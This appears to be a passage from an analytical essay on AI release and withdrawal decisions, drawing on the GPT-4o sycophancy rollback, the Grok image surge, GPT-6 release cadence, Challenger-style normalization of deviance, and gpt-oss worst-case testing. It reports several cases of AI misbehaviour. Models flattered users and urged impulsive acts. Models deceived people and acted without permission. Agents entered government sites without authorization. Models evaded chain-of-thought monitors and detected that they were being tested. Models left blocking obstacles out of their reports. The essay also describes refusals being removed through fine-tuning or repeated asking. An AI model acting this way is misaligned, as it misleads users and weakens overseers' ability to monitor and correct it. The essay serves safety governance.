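The milder options matter because companies will be most reluctant to shut a model down. Removing a model may break the products customers have built on it, drive those customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but as O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. They expect dependence to become a bigger problem as more people use AI models for more sensitive work.

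Correcting a model after release is difficult at every step. Monitoring produces more data than staff can read, and they learn to ignore alarms that go off too easily. Patient attackers can space out their activity so that no single event looks suspicious, and some harms to society may never look like an incident. A company that acts on a problem loses revenue, may breach contracts, and loses customers to less careful competitors. Repairs can take a lot of testing and may cause new faults.

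The obstacle at the fourth step is the hardest to remove. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can close the account in seconds. But if the user has already circulated the design, changing or withdrawing the model can only keep other people from using it to produce another.

Some failures also happen too quickly for people to meet and decide what to do. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that some restrictions should trigger automatically. In one of their fictional scenarios, customers start getting answers unrelated to their questions, and an automatic limit suspends the service for all but a few essential users. The security lead on the night shift then shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up, because the company's written plan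 allows it. Such a plan is also a precommitment, but it applies after release.

They also warn that companies under competitive pressure may play down risks before release and rely too much on fixing problems later. If so, a developer's confidence in its own *d* could make dangerous releases more common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, OpenAI trained the model further by scoring its answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this change, combined with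 others, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The new version praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few people's impressions against the good test results, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

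Press accounts describe a more definite warning than OpenAI does. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, identifies the version as HH and cites four employees who said that people in the A/B tests were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that OpenAI's Model Behavior team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

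The two accounts differ on how badly management behaved, but in both the doubters lost because they had no numbers. The Thiokol engineers were in the same position when NASA's managers asked them to quantify their concern about cold O-rings.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. This rule had little effect on the launch because no test was attached to it and nobody had to show that the update complied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

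OpenAI handled the reversal much better than the launch. It rolled out the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day fault reached many people.

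In the decision model, this episode seems to have a high *d* and a low *u*. OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks. If harm built up evenly and the bad version would otherwise have stayed until the next update, about 7% of the harm occurred before OpenAI removed it after five days. This estimate is rough, and an average doesn't show how badly the worst-affected people were harmed. The rollback also would not have restored the job of anyone who quit that weekend on the chatbot's encouragement.

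The high *d* may not carry over to other faults. This one was so blatant that users complained within days. Milder flattery would have pleased people in the A/B tests just as much, and OpenAI might have kept treating the results as a success. The rollback was also unusually easy because engineers had a working earlier version to return to and nobody had had time to get attached to the new one.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. Management would have decided differently in April if it had followed the first of these policies. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's doubt must be to block a launch, or who can overrule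 it, so managers who wanted to launch could still dismiss the doubt as too weak.

### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

Less than four months later, OpenAI withdrew a model that people wanted to keep. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison noted that there was no deprecation period, the usual interval between announcing a product's removal and removing it. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5.

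Many users were angry. Some complained about disrupted routines or cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Others had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building work processes around them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of the protest posts, reports that paying customers also objected to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the same movement by theme. About 8,500 deal with people's experiences of GPT-4o, and slightly more deal with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

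GPT-5 also malfunctioned on its first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Sam Altman explained that the component that chooses a model for each request had broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem far less capable than it was. OpenAI had withdrawn the older models that same day, so the obvious fallback was unavailable.

Altman gave way on 8 August, one day after the launch, and promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

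The final retirement came on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered some of the warmth people had missed. Of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and kept it available through the API.

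OpenAI's stated reasons for the removal did not involve danger, so the episode is only indirect evidence about safety. The company might have kept to its decision if it had been able to tell users that the model was harming people. But it would face the same pressure against withdrawal in a safety case. Some users will defend a fault they enjoy, and the warmth and conversational style that users said they valued in GPT-4o are close to the quality that went wrong in April.

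The decision model leaves out the loss from withdrawing, which can be large once an AI model has a following. Suppose withdrawing it would lose the company 10, in the same invented units as before, and would prevent 90 of a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. The company should then withdraw it once the chance of danger exceeds about 11%. If its staff underestimate the chance by a factor of five, as the team in the earlier example did, they will not act until the true chance is about 56%, so go fever could do as much damage at this stage as it did at the launch.

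Withdrawal would be easier if customers already had an alternative. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' contracts allow them to restrict a model, and that customers in critical industries keep a backup. OpenAI could also have kept the older models available for a few weeks after releasing GPT-5. Advance notice only helps with planned retirements, though. A developer that discovers a serious danger cannot give its users 15 days to prepare, so they need a backup beforehand.

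### The images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X where users can ask it to alter photographs, and it posts the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

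The two main estimates of how many Grok images were sexualised come from Conger and colleagues at the New York Times and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives more detail on the Center's estimate.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | About 11 days from 29 December |
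| Images in total | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Method | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | Random sample of 20,000 images |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 3 million (65%), of which about 23,000 showed children |

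The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions, and the lower one is deliberately conservative. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

People noticed the problem quickly. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post on Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. The chatbot itself writes posts for that account, so the admission may not have come from anyone at xAI. But two days later the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and it also found Nazi and Islamic State material.

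The company was slower to act. On 6 January X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X did not limit image creation until 8 January, when it restricted the feature to paying users. That greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them. On 14 January X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

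The change only partly worked. Grok mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of prominent women, and xAI removed the links its reporters had found (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Reuters had also found Grok still making sexualised images after users told it that the people shown did not consent.

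X had full control over the feature throughout because the model ran on the company's side. The case suggests that control and prompt warning are not enough for a high *d* if the fault is bringing in record traffic. A plan that depends on a company acting against its own usage figures should assume a much lower *d* than OpenAI achieved in April.

Estimating *u* is harder because nobody knows how long the craze would have lasted. If the images had kept coming at the same rate for ten weeks, the first nine days would account for 13% of them. If the craze had ended after three weeks, they would account for 43%. That is above the 40% at which a rule to hold is worthwhile in the earlier example, however alert the developer is, although a shorter craze would also mean a smaller total loss.

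In either case, at least 1.8 million images already existed by 8 January. X could delete its own copies but not the ones people had saved, and people had already seen the images.

Regulators acted after the harm had occurred. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its case against the firm that runs X, on 12 January. The case was still open at the last update on 14 October, with no finding on illegal content. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 26 January, the European Commission announced a second inquiry, into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A large fine might make the next company act sooner, but it would not help the women in the pictures.

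An automatic limit of the kind O'Brien and colleagues describe could have cut the number of images without anyone having to judge their content. If X had capped the account at three times its usual volume until a person approved an increase, the cap would have allowed about 935,000 images over the nine days instead of 4.4 million, almost 80% fewer. But it would also have blocked harmless requests, and such a cap would be triggered whenever a feature became popular for good reasons, so a company chasing growth has little incentive to set one. The cap would have to be in place before the surge, because on 6 January the people who could have imposed it were seeing the highest traffic X had ever had.

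## Frequent releases and the drift of standards

In spring 2025, OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks. By autumn 2026, it was releasing something new every week or two, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
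| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October |
| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol and Dots, personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra |
| October | Updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Luna again on 29 October |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

A company that makes frequent release decisions may get better at them, because it has more practice and loses less by delaying any one release. It may also get worse, if each release makes slightly more risk seem normal at the next.

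### Which version the tests describe

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release and revised it on three later days that month. It rewrote parts of the section on alignment, or how well the model does what people want. It also corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, added an appendix on Sol and Luna, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests.

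On 29 September it added an appendix on Dots. According to *刚刚，OpenAI版Muse来了！GPT-6.1价格打骨折，被曝要融资超2000亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 智东西, a Dot runs around the clock and has its own cloud computer and browser. The underlying model was still GPT-6 Astra, but a model that works unattended all day can do kinds of damage that a model answering one request at a time cannot. The decision to launch Dots arguably mattered as much for safety as many decisions to launch a new model.

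The version that a company tests may also differ from the one it ships. OpenAI notes in the card that its launch scores describe the version tested at the time, and that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. In December 2024 it drew criticism for a safety report whose benchmark results did not match the deployed model, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Releases GPT-4.1 Without Safety Report*. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on checkpoints, snapshots of a model taken before training is finished. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models. That may usually be true, but the flattering GPT-4o update shows that a change in late training can greatly alter a model's behaviour while its name stays the same.

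Small updates often get a shorter document. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for its two predecessors. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. This makes sense when little has changed, and fully assessing every update would leave less time for the updates that need it. But the developer has to judge that a change is small before running the tests that might show otherwise.

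### What counts as a new release in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published frameworks how they decide which changes qualify. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if one of these developers breaks its own framework.

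The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, by contrast, treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so a new version number does not by itself create a new model. The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report before they put one of the most capable models on the market. They must update the report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. If a company is making such a change deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. It must also renew the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

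Giving a model new tools without modifying the model itself might not require a new report in California, but it could under the EU's Code. The EU's test is better suited to catching gradual drift, though it too relies on the developer to notice that its earlier reasoning no longer holds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with both sets of rules. OpenAI still manages the most serious risks through its own Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The same update can therefore count as significant under one scheme but not another.

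Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how labelling a release experimental can affect when its safety documentation appears. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, first to developers and paying subscribers and within days to anyone with a free account, but published no model card, its equivalent of a system card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, after criticism. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and Google said it had kept its commitments.

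SB 53 has no specific exemption for experimental releases, but it does not count giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google's stated purpose was to collect feedback. It would be hard to argue that a release to the whole public is mainly an evaluation, but the status of a smaller preview could be disputed.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

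OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, pausing parts of its work on the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released the model on 3 September after extra safety testing and limited its most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

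GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow in October and was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had found high levels of deception. The other problem was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The Journal's report, quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), said that the model would go ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra in both areas.

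The model's unauthorized behaviour was closely related to its selling point, persistence in completing tasks. Jain said that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against such behaviour.

News outlets disagreed about whether this was a cancellation or a delay. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI dropped the version but said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement, so OpenAI's new top model arrived two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on which day in October the company had intended.

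OpenAI was under pressure to ship. Its annual developer conference began the next day, and Jackson noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Even so, its decision was the opposite of the one Thiokol made the night before the Challenger launch, and there are several possible reasons.

The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had only impressions, but measurements of the later model looked bad. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, and about seventeen months later it did so. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have blocked the launch without that promise.

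OpenAI also lost little by holding back. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale, and GPT-6.1 Sol provided a replacement headline, which Wheatley (2026) covered the next day in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. OpenAI announced 21 products, features and updates at the conference, by 智东西's count, whereas NASA had nothing else to launch on 28 January 1986, the day it launched Challenger.

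OpenAI also faced some pressure to be cautious. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Jackson adds that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave without public scrutiny.

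Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it, because the companies trailing OpenAI have strong incentives to ignore similar warnings.

### How repetition could help

The GPT-6.1 case fits the argument that a team should find it easier to listen to a warning when the next version is a few weeks away, because missing a date would set it back by little more than those weeks. Larry Mulloy, by contrast, feared a delay of months.

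Frequent releases also give a company more chances to learn. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February 2026. It also based its system for monitoring customers' use of Astra on one it had first run internally.

A short release cycle reduces the loss from dropping a version, but it also means that thorough testing takes up a larger share of a model's time at the top of its company's range. For a model that leads the range for a year, four weeks of extra tests would take about 8% of that time. GPT-6 Astra led for 75 days, so the same tests would have taken more than a third of its time.

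Organisations do not always learn the right lesson from practice either. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes. Most AI releases look successful to the company, at least for the first few weeks.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The Shuttle programme had plenty of repetition, and its engineers examined the boosters after each flight. According to the design, hot gas should never have touched the O-rings. This is how the record developed:

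| Flight | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (2nd) | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | Treated it as an isolated problem |
| February 1984 (10th) | Erosion again | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and relied on a test in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 |
| January 1985 (15th) | Soot past the first ring, on the coldest launch so far | Accepted the risk of similar damage |
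| April 1985 (17th) | The first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup ring was eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, which Mulloy then waived for each flight |

Damage to the seals between booster segments became more common as the flights went on. The Rogers Commission found a problem with the seals on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the later ones. The increase coincided with NASA's decision to raise the air pressure in a leak test of the joints. The higher pressure may have blown holes in the protective putty, so the test was probably damaging the seals it was meant to check.

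In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each acceptance became a precedent. In the next review, people asked whether the new damage was worse than the damage NASA had already accepted, and they gradually stopped asking why there was any damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anybody feeling rushed.

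NASA had described a ring eroded a third of the way through as having a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be evidence of a safety margin.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this mechanism in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In one experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm, with a 40% chance of a wheel failure that would end the mission, or to stop and wait. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with about 13% of those who knew only the odds.

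The lucky escapes should have made little difference, because everyone already knew the probability. With a 40% chance of failure per storm, a rover survives three storms in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³). Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the escapes made the danger feel smaller. In a related experiment, people rated a manager whose mission had survived by luck much closer to a successful manager than to one whose mission had failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

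These decisions were made on paper, with no career or spacecraft at stake, so the effect may not be as large in practice. Its direction also depends on how people see the near miss. In later work with Matthew Cronin (2012), Tinsley and Dillon found that a near miss could make people more cautious when it reminded them how close the disaster had come. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is an example, since its agents had visibly misbehaved. The danger Vaughan describes is greater when a developer releases a model with a known weakness and nothing conspicuous happens.

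### Shrinking time for tests

Testing time is one of the few standards that outsiders have been able to compare over several years. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI fit the main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 some testers had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model that reasoned step by step.

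The six-month figure covers all the safety work on GPT-4, while the one-week figure covers only some of the tests or testers, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI also attributed part of the reduction to automation. Still, the trend is large enough that the differences in definition probably do not explain all of it.

No comparable figures seem to be public for 2026, and the available evidence is mixed. The US government saw GPT-5.6 about a month before its launch, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to test it more. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before its staff can use the model widely. But on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson describes. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in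 a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor.

### Comparing each version with the last

GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a natural test, because the company has already accepted the predecessor and can run both through the same scenarios. But small increases in risk compound. If each version may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor may be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as risky as the original, although no single increase looked serious.

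Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If ten further releases each carried the same risk, the chance of at least one disaster among them would be 9.6%. If each release were instead 10% riskier than the one before, the chance would be about 16%.

Statistical noise makes such growth hard to see even if the company intends to allow none. If a model misbehaves in 5% of test scenarios and its successor in 5.5%, the expected counts over 1,000 scenarios are 50 and 55, but chance alone typically moves each count by about seven. Detecting the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 31,000 scenarios per model. After ten successive 10% increases, the rate would be 13%, and about 200 scenarios per model would be enough to detect the difference from the original. Keeping an old version as a fixed reference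 therefore helps protect against drift with little extra testing.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones is difficult in practice because the tests change too. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because it keeps revising its policies, graders and data. To make a comparison, it would have to run the old model through the new tests, as it did in that card with GPT-5.6 Sol.

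Drift can also be for the better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A halving would offset about seven successive 10% increases. However, Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework, so each remaining failure could do more harm.

Standards can also drift in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. If several companies had such a clause, a release by the least careful of them could lead the others to lower their standards.

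In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo offered a more general explanation for why people miss this kind of accumulation. They argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique, ignoring both similar past decisions and the many still to come. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they rely on the details of the current plan rather than on how such plans usually turn out.

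One of OpenAI's roughly five major updates to GPT-4o went badly wrong after passing its tests. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the team judging the next update should have started with a risk estimate of about one in five and lowered it if the test results were good.

Treating decisions as unique can also make people too timid. Kahneman and Lovallo discuss a coin toss that pays $200 or loses $100. Many people refuse a single toss but would gladly take a hundred, where the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000. By the same reasoning, a company that judged every update alone might hold back too many harmless ones. This lesson applies only to losses that a company and the public can absorb and average out. A 1% chance of an irreversible disaster per release becomes about 40% over fifty releases, and after a disaster there may be no later releases to make up for it.

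### What the AI record supports

The evidence that frequent releases make it easier to hold a model back is fairly direct but rests on very few cases. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held models back in 2026. The public usually hears about cancellations but rarely about doubts that managers overruled, so nobody can say how often companies release a model despite such doubts. OpenAI has not said what score GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed, so nobody outside the company can check whether it changed its standard before the next version passed. Most of the evidence comes from one company, and its rivals may behave differently.

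The evidence that standards have drifted is more scattered. Testing time fell between 2023 and 2025, and companies have released models with late or missing reports. The closest parallel to the seal record is the ability of OpenAI's models to evade monitoring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. OpenAI disclosed these findings and released the model, judging it safer overall.

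In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors in some tests. The model's alignment scores were otherwise about the same as GPT-6 Astra's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, though in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Two successive increases in the ability to evade monitors are not yet a pattern like NASA's, and OpenAI may have been right to accept both. But it has not published a level of evasion at which it would refuse to release the next model.

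## Releasing model weights, which cannot be recalled

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o and drop GPT-6.1 Astra because it still held the weights of both. Publishing a model's weights is the release step that most resembles a rocket launch, because anyone can download them and their copies will keep working whatever the developer later decides.

### What the developer gives up

People who have downloaded a model can copy it, alter it, run it as a service and pass it on. All of this happens outside the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent", in the words of *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

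A developer that keeps the weights can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some protection remains after release, mainly the model's training to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can often undo that training with far less effort than it took to build the model. Sometimes users can get past refusals without any retraining. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

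In the decision model from the first section, publishing weights takes *d* to nearly zero, because the developer has almost no way to act on harm even if it hears about it. With the earlier invented numbers, a benefit of 2 and a loss of 100, publishing makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 2%. For a model offered through an API, which the developer can withdraw and usually would, the limit is about 10.5%, roughly five times as high.

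Releasing weights still isn't exactly like a launch. Harm from published weights builds up over months, and other people can reduce it, for example by repairing the software that hackers would attack, whereas nobody could do anything for Challenger's crew after the boosters lit. But the people who have to make those repairs usually had no say in the release.

### Testing the worst version first

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how frequently the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this describes only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. They worked at OpenAI and built altered versions themselves as the company prepared to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

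They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, without damaging its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They kept the resulting models private and compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and, for biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

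The released version was the wrong one to measure, as one biology test shows. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally beat the other open-weight models, but by small margins. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

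The hacking version hardly improved. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to succeed on 75% of them. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking itself.

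OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company had to settle whether attackers could train the model to reach the "High" level of danger in its Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after training of the kind attackers might use. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

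The study is a good model for testing before an irreversible step because OpenAI tried hard to make its own product look dangerous. OpenAI also had a standard for the first question before it had the results, but not for the second, because nobody had defined how large an advance would count as significant.

The argument that gpt-oss was below High also depends on o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. Any mistake in judging o3 would carry over to gpt-oss, and the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3. Wallace and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests measured harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skill. They did not give the rival models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

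The weights of gpt-oss will not change, but methods for eliciting their capabilities will improve, so someone in 2027 will be able to use techniques that OpenAI did not have in 2025. A worst-case test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a developer should leave a margin between the test result and the limit it sets.

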